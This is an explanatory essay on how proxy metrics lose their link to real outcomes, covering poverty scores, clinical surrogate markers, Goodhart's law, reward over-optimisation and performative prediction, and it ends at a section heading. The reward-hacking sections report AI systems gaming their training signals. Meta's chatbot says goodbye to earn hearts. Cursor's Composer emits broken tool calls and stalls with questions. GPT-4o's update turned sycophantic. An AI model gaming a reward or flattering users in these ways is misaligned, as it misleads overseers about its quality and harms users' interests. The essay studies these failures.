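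A study in Burkina Faso compared a poverty score with the judgement of local people. In 2007, communities in the Nouna area selected the poorest 30% of their households to receive half-price health insurance. Residents met to discuss what made a household poor, then elected three informants. Each informant sorted cards, one for each household, and the three agreed on a final list.

Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020), in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, used a survey of 833 households to calculate a hypothetical proxy means test for the same year. They compared the two methods on the 675 households they could also find in the communities' records. At the start, the score identified poor households 14% more accurately than the communities did. Twelve months later, its error rate was 12% higher than the communities', and after 30 months the two differed by less than 2%.

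In the later journal version, *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, Hillebrecht and colleagues claim only that the score's initial advantage had disappeared by 12 months, so the loss of the advantage is better established than the reversal.

Hillebrecht and colleagues find several reasons why the communities' choices lasted better. The weights that communities gave to the usual household characteristics were better suited to predicting future consumption than current consumption. Communities also considered characteristics that such scores usually omit, like movable possessions, and they seem to have known things that the researchers couldn't easily observe. Adding the communities' choices to 26 recorded characteristics improved predictions of poverty a year later by 25%, but did not improve predictions of poverty at the time.

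The insurance vouchers might have reduced poverty among the selected households, making the communities' choices look worse in later years. Hillebrecht and colleagues consider this unlikely because the discount raised enrolment among eligible households by only 1.1 percentage points and was worth about $1.20 per person a year.

A score fitted to current consumption is most accurate at the start, so comparing it with other scores only then favours it. Comparing two proxies only on the experiments used to build one of them creates the same bias. The proxy that does better in such a comparison may also go out of date sooner.

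### How much change a proxy can bear

Before new outcomes are available, a team can still ask how much the relation would have to change for a gain in the proxy to mean a loss in the outcome. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, developed a way to calculate this for clinical trials. They assume that an earlier trial, A, measured both the proxy S and the outcome Y, while a new trial, B, measured only S and found that the treatment raised it. The calculation has four steps:

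1. Use trial A to estimate the average outcome at each value of the proxy, separately for the treated and control groups. This gives two curves, μ₁(s) and μ₀(s).
2. Randomly alter both curves to represent what the relation might be in trial B.
3. Use the altered curves to predict an outcome for each participant in trial B from their proxy value. The average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group is one possible treatment effect on Y.
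4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 500.

The resilience probability is the share of these simulated effects that are negative. Despite its name, a high value means that harm is likely. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, such as the 10th, which 90% of them exceed. The resilience set contains every assumption about the size and shape of the alterations for which the bound is zero or higher.

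In one version, Hsiao and colleagues draw the alterations from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. It has two parameters. The variance σ² determines how large the deviations from the old curve are, and the length θ determines how far along the proxy's scale a deviation extends. The covariance between the deviations at proxy values s and s′ is

σ² × exp(−(s − s′)² / (2θ²))

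Simulation isn't strictly necessary in this version, because the possible effects follow a normal distribution. Its mean, m, is the effect that the old curves predict for trial B, and its standard deviation, v, grows in proportion to σ. The two measures are then

resilience probability = Φ(−m / v)

resilience bound = m − 1.28v

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 corresponds to the 10th percentile.

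Suppose the old curves predict that a change to the assistant will raise retention by 0.76 percentage points. If the team thinks drift could alter this effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the resilience probability is 6% and the bound is +0.12 points. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the probability is 14% and the bound is −0.14 points. The bound reaches zero at a standard deviation of 0.59 points, so the resilience set contains all assumptions that give a standard deviation up to that value.

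Hsiao and colleagues applied their method to two HIV trials that each compared a three-drug treatment with a two-drug one. The proxy was the change in CD4 cell count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of HIV RNA in the blood. They had both measures for 830 patients in Trial A (ACTG 320), but only CD4 counts for the 352 patients in Trial B (ACTG 193A).

At σ² = 1.25 and θ = 2, the resilience probability was 0.014, or 7 of the 500 simulated effects. The 10th-percentile bound was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.11. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that the risk of a sign reversal may be low, but the bound is negative at σ² = 5 and θ = 5.

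The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much more drift the HIV result could tolerate. Under the normal distribution, they imply a mean effect of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If θ stays at 2, the bound would reach zero at a σ² of about 3.7, three times the value that Hsiao and colleagues chose. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how much the relation between CD4 counts and HIV RNA varies between trials, which can't be determined from these two trials.

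Hsiao and colleagues set σ² and θ by hand and acknowledge that a single earlier study gives no clear way to estimate them. They tested the method on simulated data, and its estimates were close to the true values. But in the main tests, the simulated drift came from the same family of curves that the method assumed.

For online experiments, the method also assumes that the curves for the treated and control groups change independently. But much real drift, such as a seasonal fall in retention, affects both groups alike and cancels out of the treatment effect. If most drift is of this kind, independent changes of the same size will exaggerate the risk.

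In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the size of the alterations from several earlier studies instead of fixing it by hand. They treat each study's curve as a random deviation from a common curve, and estimate σ² and θ from how much the curves differ. They then draw possible curves for the new study from the same distribution and calculate the resilience probability as before.

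This method assumes that the new study will differ from the old ones only as much as they differed from one another, so no one has to guess the size of the shift. That may be reasonable for another trial of a similar drug in similar patients, but it's doubtful for a product whose users are changing steadily in one direction. If past experiments with the assistant gave slopes between 0.35 and 0.41, the method would imply that a slope of 0.08 is practically impossible, even if the share of new users had since fallen from 80% to 30%.

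Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, prepare for the worst case instead of assigning probabilities. Distributionally robust methods choose the option with the best worst-case performance across the distributions the analyst considers possible. Liu and colleagues focus on an uncertainty that exists even in a perfect randomised trial. Each patient receives either the treatment or the control, so nobody can observe whether the treatment improved the proxy and the outcome in the same patients.

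Their method looks for the transformation of the proxy that best predicts individual treatment effects on the outcome in the worst case. With one proxy multiplied by a number b, the measure of success is

R = 2bc − b²G

where c is the average product of a patient's treatment effects on the proxy and the outcome, and G is the average squared effect on the proxy. Ignoring the proxy means setting b to zero, which gives R = 0. To simplify, suppose that G is known to be 1 and c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Choosing b = 0.3, the middle of the range, gives R = −0.03 in the worst case, which is worse than ignoring the proxy. The safest choice, b = 0.1, guarantees R = 0.01. If c could be zero or negative, the method would set b to zero and not use the proxy at all.

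Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with trials in chronic kidney disease, evaluating the 18-month change in kidney filtration rate as a proxy for the two-year change. The method can also transfer results to a population with different baseline characteristics, but it assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same distribution of proxies and outcomes in both populations. If the team recorded account age, the method could handle a fall in the assistant's share of new users from 80% to 30%, but not a fall in the slope among new users from 0.5 to 0.125. The worst case covers only the unobserved link between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and the analyst decides which links to consider possible.

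Proxy data alone can't show whether the assumed limits on drift are right, since a test can produce the same reaction scores whether the slope relating scores to retention is 0.38 or 0.08. A change in the distribution of scores may suggest that different people are using the assistant, but the scores can look normal even when their relation to retention has changed.

A post on the World Bank's data blog describes this problem in poverty estimates. When an economic shock hits, people's welfare can fall sharply while their housing, possessions, education and household size barely change. A model that relies on these characteristics therefore predicts almost no change in poverty. More sophisticated machine learning doesn't solve the problem, because the inputs contain no sign of the shock.

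## How optimising the proxy changes what a gain in it means

The effect slope can also fall even when the same people use a system for the same tasks and react to it exactly as before, because some changes raise the score without making the product better. If a team measured its slope when most gains came from real improvements, the slope will overstate the value of later gains that do not.

### Two ways to raise a score

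Suppose every change to the AI assistant moves the reaction score by v + g, where v is the part that comes from better answers and g is the part that comes from things that don't improve the answers, such as a larger thumbs-up button or a compliment at the end of each answer. Each point of v raises 60-day retention by 0.5 percentage points, while each point of g lowers it by 0.1 percentage points because the compliments irritate some users.

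effect on S = v + g

effect on Y = 0.5v − 0.1g

The effect slope is the covariance of these two effects across experiments, divided by the variance of the effect on S. If v and g vary independently, the terms that multiply one by the other drop out, which leaves

slope = (0.5 × Var(v) − 0.1 × Var(g)) / (Var(v) + Var(g))

Suppose that at validation v has a variance of 4 and g has a variance of 1. The slope is then (2 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.38. If the variances later become 1 and 4, the slope falls to (0.5 − 0.4) / 5 = 0.02. A change that adds 2 points to the score then retains 400 more users per million instead of 7,600, even though a point of v and a point of g each have the same effect on retention as before. The slope reaches zero when the variance of g is five times that of v. It reaches zero sooner if the changes with the most flattery also tend to give worse answers. For example, with variances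 of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −0.5, the slope is −0.025.

The formula resembles the one for a changing mix of users, but the team can't correct for this shift by reweighting. It can count its new users, but it can't separate v from g because an experiment measures only their sum.

Launching the highest-scoring changes does not by itself cause the fall. Suppose v and g follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, a change that raises the score by 4 points then contains 3.2 points of v and 0.8 of g, and raises retention by 1.52 percentage points. This equals 0.38 × 4, so the slope is as accurate for the highest-scoring changes as for the others in the pool.

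The problem starts when selection affects which changes the team tries next. In the validation experiments, engineers were mostly trying to improve answers, and changes in g were accidental. Once the team uses the score to decide what to launch, it drops ideas that don't raise the score and repeats those that do, whatever the reason for the gain. Suppose the effort needed to raise either component grows with the square of the increase, and raising g takes a quarter of the effort of raising v by the same amount. An optimiser that maximises v + g for a fixed effort, v² + g²/4, will choose g = 4v. A 2-point gain then consists of 0.4 points of v and 1.6 of g, and raises retention by only 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.04 percentage points.

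Selection from a fixed pool can also mislead if g occasionally takes extreme values. With the validation variances, the best of 1,000 ordinary changes would add about 7 points to the score. If one of the 1,000 contains a logging error that adds 50 points, that change will rank first.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it in a model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation becomes negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cautions that correlation is only a first check and that the behaviour of the goal matters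 more. With normal errors, for example, the average value of the goal keeps rising with the score even as the correlation among the top scores fades.

### Features built to move the metric

A Spotify user who likes a song probably intends to hear it again, so likes can serve as an early sign of retention. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at the company, describes how a team designing for likes can raise them without improving the music, by enlarging the button, moving it somewhere more prominent or adding an animation. He reports having seen teams raise a proxy by 20% in this way and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved. He gives no data on these experiments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

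Schultzberg accepts that optimising for likes would work if likes themselves caused people to stay, but a team would have to establish that the effect on retention comes from the likes themselves and continues as their number grows. Someone with hundreds of liked songs may gain nothing from liking another. Users who liked songs because of an animation may even return to a library full of music they don't love, and each point of g would then do harm.

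Combining several proxies into one prediction doesn't remove the problem. Companies often forecast a user's lifetime value from early behaviour, much as a surrogate index does. If the model gives likes a large weight, a feature that raises likes by 15% also raises the forecast. Schultzberg points out that companies usually choose inputs for their correlation with long-term outcomes, without considering which ones their product teams might push up. Teams that don't know what goes into the forecast can push up those inputs by accident, and it may take months for anyone to notice that lifetime value hasn't risen.

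At a workshop organised by Sigerson and colleagues, one participant gave a hypothetical example of what the group called metric gaming. In the example, past experiments show that changes which raise engagement at 7 days also raise it at 60 days, so a team sends users a notification every 7 days. Without the notification, 50% of users would have been active on day 7. It brings in another 4% for a quick look, so the proxy rises by 4 percentage points. Day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, so engagement that day may not rise. In the past experiments, people came back on day 7 because they found the product useful, but the extra 4% come back because of the notification.

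An AI model can also raise its score by changing what people ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model could improve on its objective by inducing users to send prompts it already handles well, without getting better at any given prompt. If the model scores 90 on easy requests and 50 on hard ones, an even mix gives an average of 70. If its manner leads some users to stop bringing it hard requests, and these fall to a quarter of the total, the average rises to 80.

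### Reward over-optimisation in the laboratory

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection part of training. A language model writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is a proxy because it is trained to predict people's judgements.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of what happens when a model is optimised against a proxy reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the true reward throughout. They tracked this reward against the KL divergence, K, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of K and then declined.

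A curve with this shape is √K − 0.1K. If the proxy reward rises as √K, each extra point of proxy reward adds about one point of true reward at first. Further points add less and less, until at a proxy reward of 5 another point adds nothing. The true reward then falls, and at a proxy reward of 10 it is back where it started. Experiments on models near the start of the curve would yield a high effect slope and would not reveal the peak.

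Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that results from this and related methods also get worse as the model moves further from its starting point. It treats wordiness, flattery and fabricated reasoning as complementary ways for a model to raise the proxy reward without improving its answers.

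A proxy reward can climb without even an initial rise in the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, and a rolling correlation between them hovered around zero. Optimising the proxy also pushed the model's answers to the length limit.

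In both experiments, the researchers could calculate the true reward at every step. A company that has to wait 60 days for the true outcome must train without it in the meantime, possibly through many versions of the model.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of a company training a chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, but 10% of the million training examples had one.

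The first of two pieces of evidence for this proxy was its association with retention, defined as activity between days 8 and 14 after a user's first day. In a regression that controlled for several characteristics, such as the number of prompts on the first day, users whose heart ratio that day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. Both are individual-level associations from observational data, and people who already like the chatbot may send more hearts and stay longer.

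The other evidence came from A/B tests of ten earlier models, none optimised directly for Love reactions. Han and colleagues compared the reward model's average predicted score for each model on 10,000 fixed prompts with the actual change in Love reactions, and found a correlation of 0.95. With ten models, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relation was clearly strong. But the correlation doesn't show whether more Love reactions lead to more retention.

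Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. The weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They trained each version for around 10,000 steps, repeatedly choosing the best of four candidate responses and applying a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions.

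| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in actual Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model still ranked the three versions correctly after training had optimised for it. The 9.7% gain is much less certain than the 28% gain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that range assumes that prompts are independent, although one user may send many.

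Han and colleagues calculate that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. On the usual scale for reward models of this type, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 would mean that annotators preferred the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The word "bye" became more common because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for raising a reward in ways its designers did not intend.

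However, the farewells explain little of the gain. If an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and each earned twice the usual number of Love reactions, the total would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main visible change was a more cheerful tone, while length barely changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Whether a cheerful tone counts as v or g depends on whether it makes people better off or more likely to stay, which is much harder to judge than whether a goodbye is misplaced.

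Han and colleagues report no retention result for the optimised models, and list retention among the signals to explore in future. The effect slope for changes optimised on hearts is therefore unknown. Because they randomly assigned users to the three versions, comparing how many users of each version returned would have been the natural way to measure it.

Their own regression also implies that the gain in love reactions could have done very little for retention. Love reactions rose from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point rise increases the odds of retention by 8%, a 0.028-point rise increases them by about 0.02%. For a product that keeps 40% of its new users, that is about 50 more retained users per million new users. This assumes that the regression describes a causal effect and counts love reactions as a share of all messages. An experiment would need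 more than a billion users in each group to reliably detect a difference this small. Less helpful answers or fewer follow-up questions could easily have a larger effect on retention, in either direction.

### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses to the version they are using. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can turn these responses into rewards, update the model, run its usual tests and release a new version in about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

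Jackson and colleagues don't report baselines, margins of error or how long the tests ran. The first two measures resemble the user responses that Cursor trains on, so they are not an independent check on the reward. Faster replies alone might also reduce complaints.

Cursor found two ways in which training had raised Composer's reward without improving the model. The first involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken tool call carries no penalty. Training therefore made Composer produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

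In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it didn't write. Such questions are often appropriate, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

This behaviour could also make a measure of persistent edits look better. If users keep 80 of every 100 edits, and Composer then avoids 20 risky ones, 8 of which users would have kept, they keep 72 of the remaining 80. The share that persists rises from 80% to 90%, but users get 8 fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether their measure is a share of edits or of requests, and only a share of edits would have this flaw.

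Jackson and colleagues argue that training a model on live use makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. If the reward accurately measures what users want, they add, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That condition assumes the problem doesn't exist, since a reward can be gamed precisely where it fails to capture what users want. Cursor's own examples don't support the argument very well either. Users presumably noticed failed tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples before they could affect the reward. Cursor says it found the problem with clarifying questions through its monitoring.

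The argument works best for faults that users recognise quickly and that the company records. Code suits it relatively well, because a program that doesn't run is hard to overlook. But Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may take months to surface. Users also won't object if they like what the model is doing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

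OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the two-path model, the primary reward had kept g small, and reducing its influence made g an easier way to score well.

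The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Such tests can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

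Return rates did not reveal the problem either. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version validated users and prolonged conversations too readily. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the release.

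Whether this counts as a divergence depends on what the true outcome is. If it is retention, nobody has shown a divergence, because early return rates rose along with approval and OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could observe retention at 60 days. Approval and return rates did diverge from the true outcome if that outcome is the user's welfare, since both rose while welfare got worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI has published no effect slope from before or after the update, so we can't tell from this case how far the relation between proxy and outcome drifted.

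Experimental evidence suggests that people prefer responses that harm them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* summarises three experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues with 2,405 participants. A single sycophantic exchange reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%, yet participants preferred the sycophantic models. A team that optimised for preference would therefore select responses that made users less willing to repair their relationships. The experiments measured intentions soon after the exchange, not lasting welfare.

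Retention can itself be a poor proxy for welfare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to count every additional visit as a benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

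Slingshot AI, which develops the mental-health chatbot Ash, has faced this problem. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) explains that depression questionnaires are hard to administer at scale, while the chatbot automatically logs each time a user returns. The researchers therefore optimised retention together with signals related to welfare, to limit the ways the model could raise retention. They tested the result on simulated users, using predicted retention, so its effect on patients is unknown.

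### Two further cases from 2026

A reward can also produce a habit well outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that the main cause was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

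The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. As these mentions became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. A company that looked for side effects only where it had applied the reward would have missed the second increase. Complaints and reports from users and employees prompted the investigations, because no test score had dropped sharply. OpenAI reports no effect on retention, and an occasional goblin may do no harm, so this is evidence about how g spreads but not about how much harm it does.

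Optimising for an early signal can also improve the later outcome. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns from rewards based on clicks. In a 30-day A/B test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. Clicks may be a safer target for search suggestions than for advertisements, because a useful suggestion can lead to a purchase the same day.

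The 30-day test evaluated the whole system, however, so other parts of it may have contributed more to the gains than the click reward did. A separate ten-day test isolated the effect of the daily updates based on users' clicks and found a higher click-through rate, but *AIGQ* gives no figures from that test for orders or retention.

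## How the deployed system alters its own validation data

A deployed system partly shapes the data used to validate it. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Performative Prediction* and call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The bank's records will seem to confirm the model, although the model helped cause the defaults.

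Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app that directs everyone leaving a concert onto the fastest road. The road then jams, even though no driver is trying to manipulate the app.

A team that rechecks its proxy after launch faces the same difficulty, because its new data on S and Y come from a world the system has already changed.

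### Stable models and good models

Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe the problem. θ is a model's settings, and D(θ) is the data that people generate once a model with those settings is in use. In performative prediction, unlike in ordinary machine learning, the data depend on which model the developer chooses. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data generated when that model is in use.

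When a deployed model loses accuracy, companies usually retrain it on recent data, deploy the new version and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a performatively stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it generates. A performatively optimal model instead has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself generate.

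A stable model can perform very badly. Suppose a video service chooses how heavily to promote documentaries, θ, and viewers' interest in them, z, settles at 0.75θ. The service gains θz from the promotion and loses θ²/2 because other programmes get less space. At each retraining, an analyst treats current interest as fixed and calculates the best level of promotion for it, which is θ = z.

| Promotion now | Interest it creates | Actual net gain | Best promotion for that interest | Expected net gain |
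|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each update looks like an improvement when judged on the current data, but it makes the service worse off. The process ends when the service promotes no documentaries and viewers have no interest in them. This state is stable, because promoting documentaries to uninterested viewers would only waste space, but zero is also the worst level of promotion the service could choose.

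The video service is invented, but the mathematics comes from Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021). *Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In this example, retraining converges if interest moves by less than one unit per unit of promotion, but it converges to the worst point if interest moves by more than half a unit. The example is deliberately extreme. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly enough to the model.

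*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check a model's stability using that model's own data, but to check its optimality, the developer must know what data other models would have generated. Good results on recent data are therefore weak evidence that a deployed system is good.

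### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a simpler case, in which a prediction affects a person's outcome but not the person's characteristics. It writes the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is the person's characteristics and ŷ is the prediction. Some American school districts, for example, predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The prediction doesn't change a pupil's past test scores, but the help may change whether the pupil graduates. If it does, a prediction that was correct when it was made will look wrong afterwards.

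Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting an outcome from steering it, and the two goals can conflict. In a variant of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the probability of an event is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 76.7% is stable, because issuing it makes the true probability 76.7%. But a forecast of 90% has a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, even though the true probability is then only 80%, because it makes the event more certain. If the event is a loan default, the forecast with the smaller error causes more defaults.

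Kim and Perdomo also prove that ordinary learning methods can find near-optimal decisions for many goals at once if the data come from decisions assigned at random. A company's usual records don't meet that condition, since they show each person's outcome only under the prediction the model made.

### A risk score that hides the risk it helps prevent

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the data used to fit the next version of the score. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The original score estimates a patient's risk when doctors do not have the score. Doctors then treat the patients with high scores, and fewer of them fall ill. If analysts refit the score to the new records, it estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old score. Liley and colleagues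 call this kind of refitting "naive updating".

Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see this from the score and take patients off the drug. The next version of the score learns from patients who were on the drug when the hospital calculated their scores but stopped soon afterwards, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, with full treatment at a score of 50%, the risk after treatment is 50 − 0.8 × score, in percentage points. Each new version of the score equals the risk observed under the previous version.

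| Version | Score | Share of full treatment | Risk after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 3 | 42% | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 37% | 74% | 20% |
| Final | 28% | 56% | 28% |

The second version does the most harm. It rates the patient as low-risk because the first version worked, so the patient gets little treatment and the risk rises to 42%. The score eventually settles at 28%, close to the 30% or so that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give. At that point it matches the observed risk exactly, but the patient receives about half the treatment that the untreated risk would justify.

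Repeated updating doesn't always make the score settle. If doctors fully treat only people who score above 25%, the patient's score alternates between 50% and 10% forever, and the patient gets treatment under every other version. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth responses, the score keeps oscillating if, near the balance point, raising it by one percentage point lowers the risk after treatment by at least one percentage point.

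Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can appear to perform worse once doctors act on the score, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. These results are mathematical and assume that each version starts with new patients from the same population and that earlier treatment has worn off. They therefore establish that the bias can occur, but not how large it is in hospitals. Liley and colleagues consider naive updating acceptable when a score only informs patients and nobody acts on it.

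Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the argument to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They note that refitting the score only to women who were scored but not treated doesn't solve the problem. Their remedy is a holdout set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. They add that American regulators have proposed letting developers update such scores without new approval, which could leave the bias undetected.

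### Rechecking a proxy on data the system has shaped

The same thing can happen to a proxy reward when the product acts on it. Suppose that 30% of the AI assistant's users with a reaction score of 40 stay for 60 days, compared with 50% of those with a score of 60. Assume that the score itself accounts for the difference, so each point corresponds to 1 percentage point of retention. The team then offers personal help to everyone who scores below 50, which raises their retention by 12 percentage points. In the new data, 42% of users who score 40 stay, compared with 50% of those who score 60, so each point now corresponds to only 0.4 percentage points of retention.

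If the team concludes that low scores no longer matter much and withdraws the help, retention among low scorers falls back to 30%. Liley and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to concluding from a low rate of influenza that vaccination is unnecessary.

A product can also make its proxy look like a better guide to retention than it is. If the team instead gives faster answers to everyone who scores above 50, and this raises their retention by 12 points, the figures become 30% and 62% and the slope rises to 1.6. But 12 points of that 32-point gap come from the faster answers.

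Randomised experiments don't fully avoid the problem, because the treated and control groups both use the current product. With personal help in place, a change that raises users' scores from 40 to 60 increases their retention by 20 points through the higher score and lowers it by 12 because they lose the help. The experiment correctly measures the net gain of 8 points, but the resulting slope of 0.4 applies only while the help continues. A team that ends the help needs a new estimate.

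Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because the world changed or because people acted on its predictions. Refitting to recent data is a reasonable response to a changed population, but it can introduce bias if the system caused the change.

A system can also stop generating the data that would reveal a fault. For example, when Cursor's coding model put off risky edits by asking questions, it produced no evidence about whether users would have kept those edits.

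### Lenders, applicants and creators

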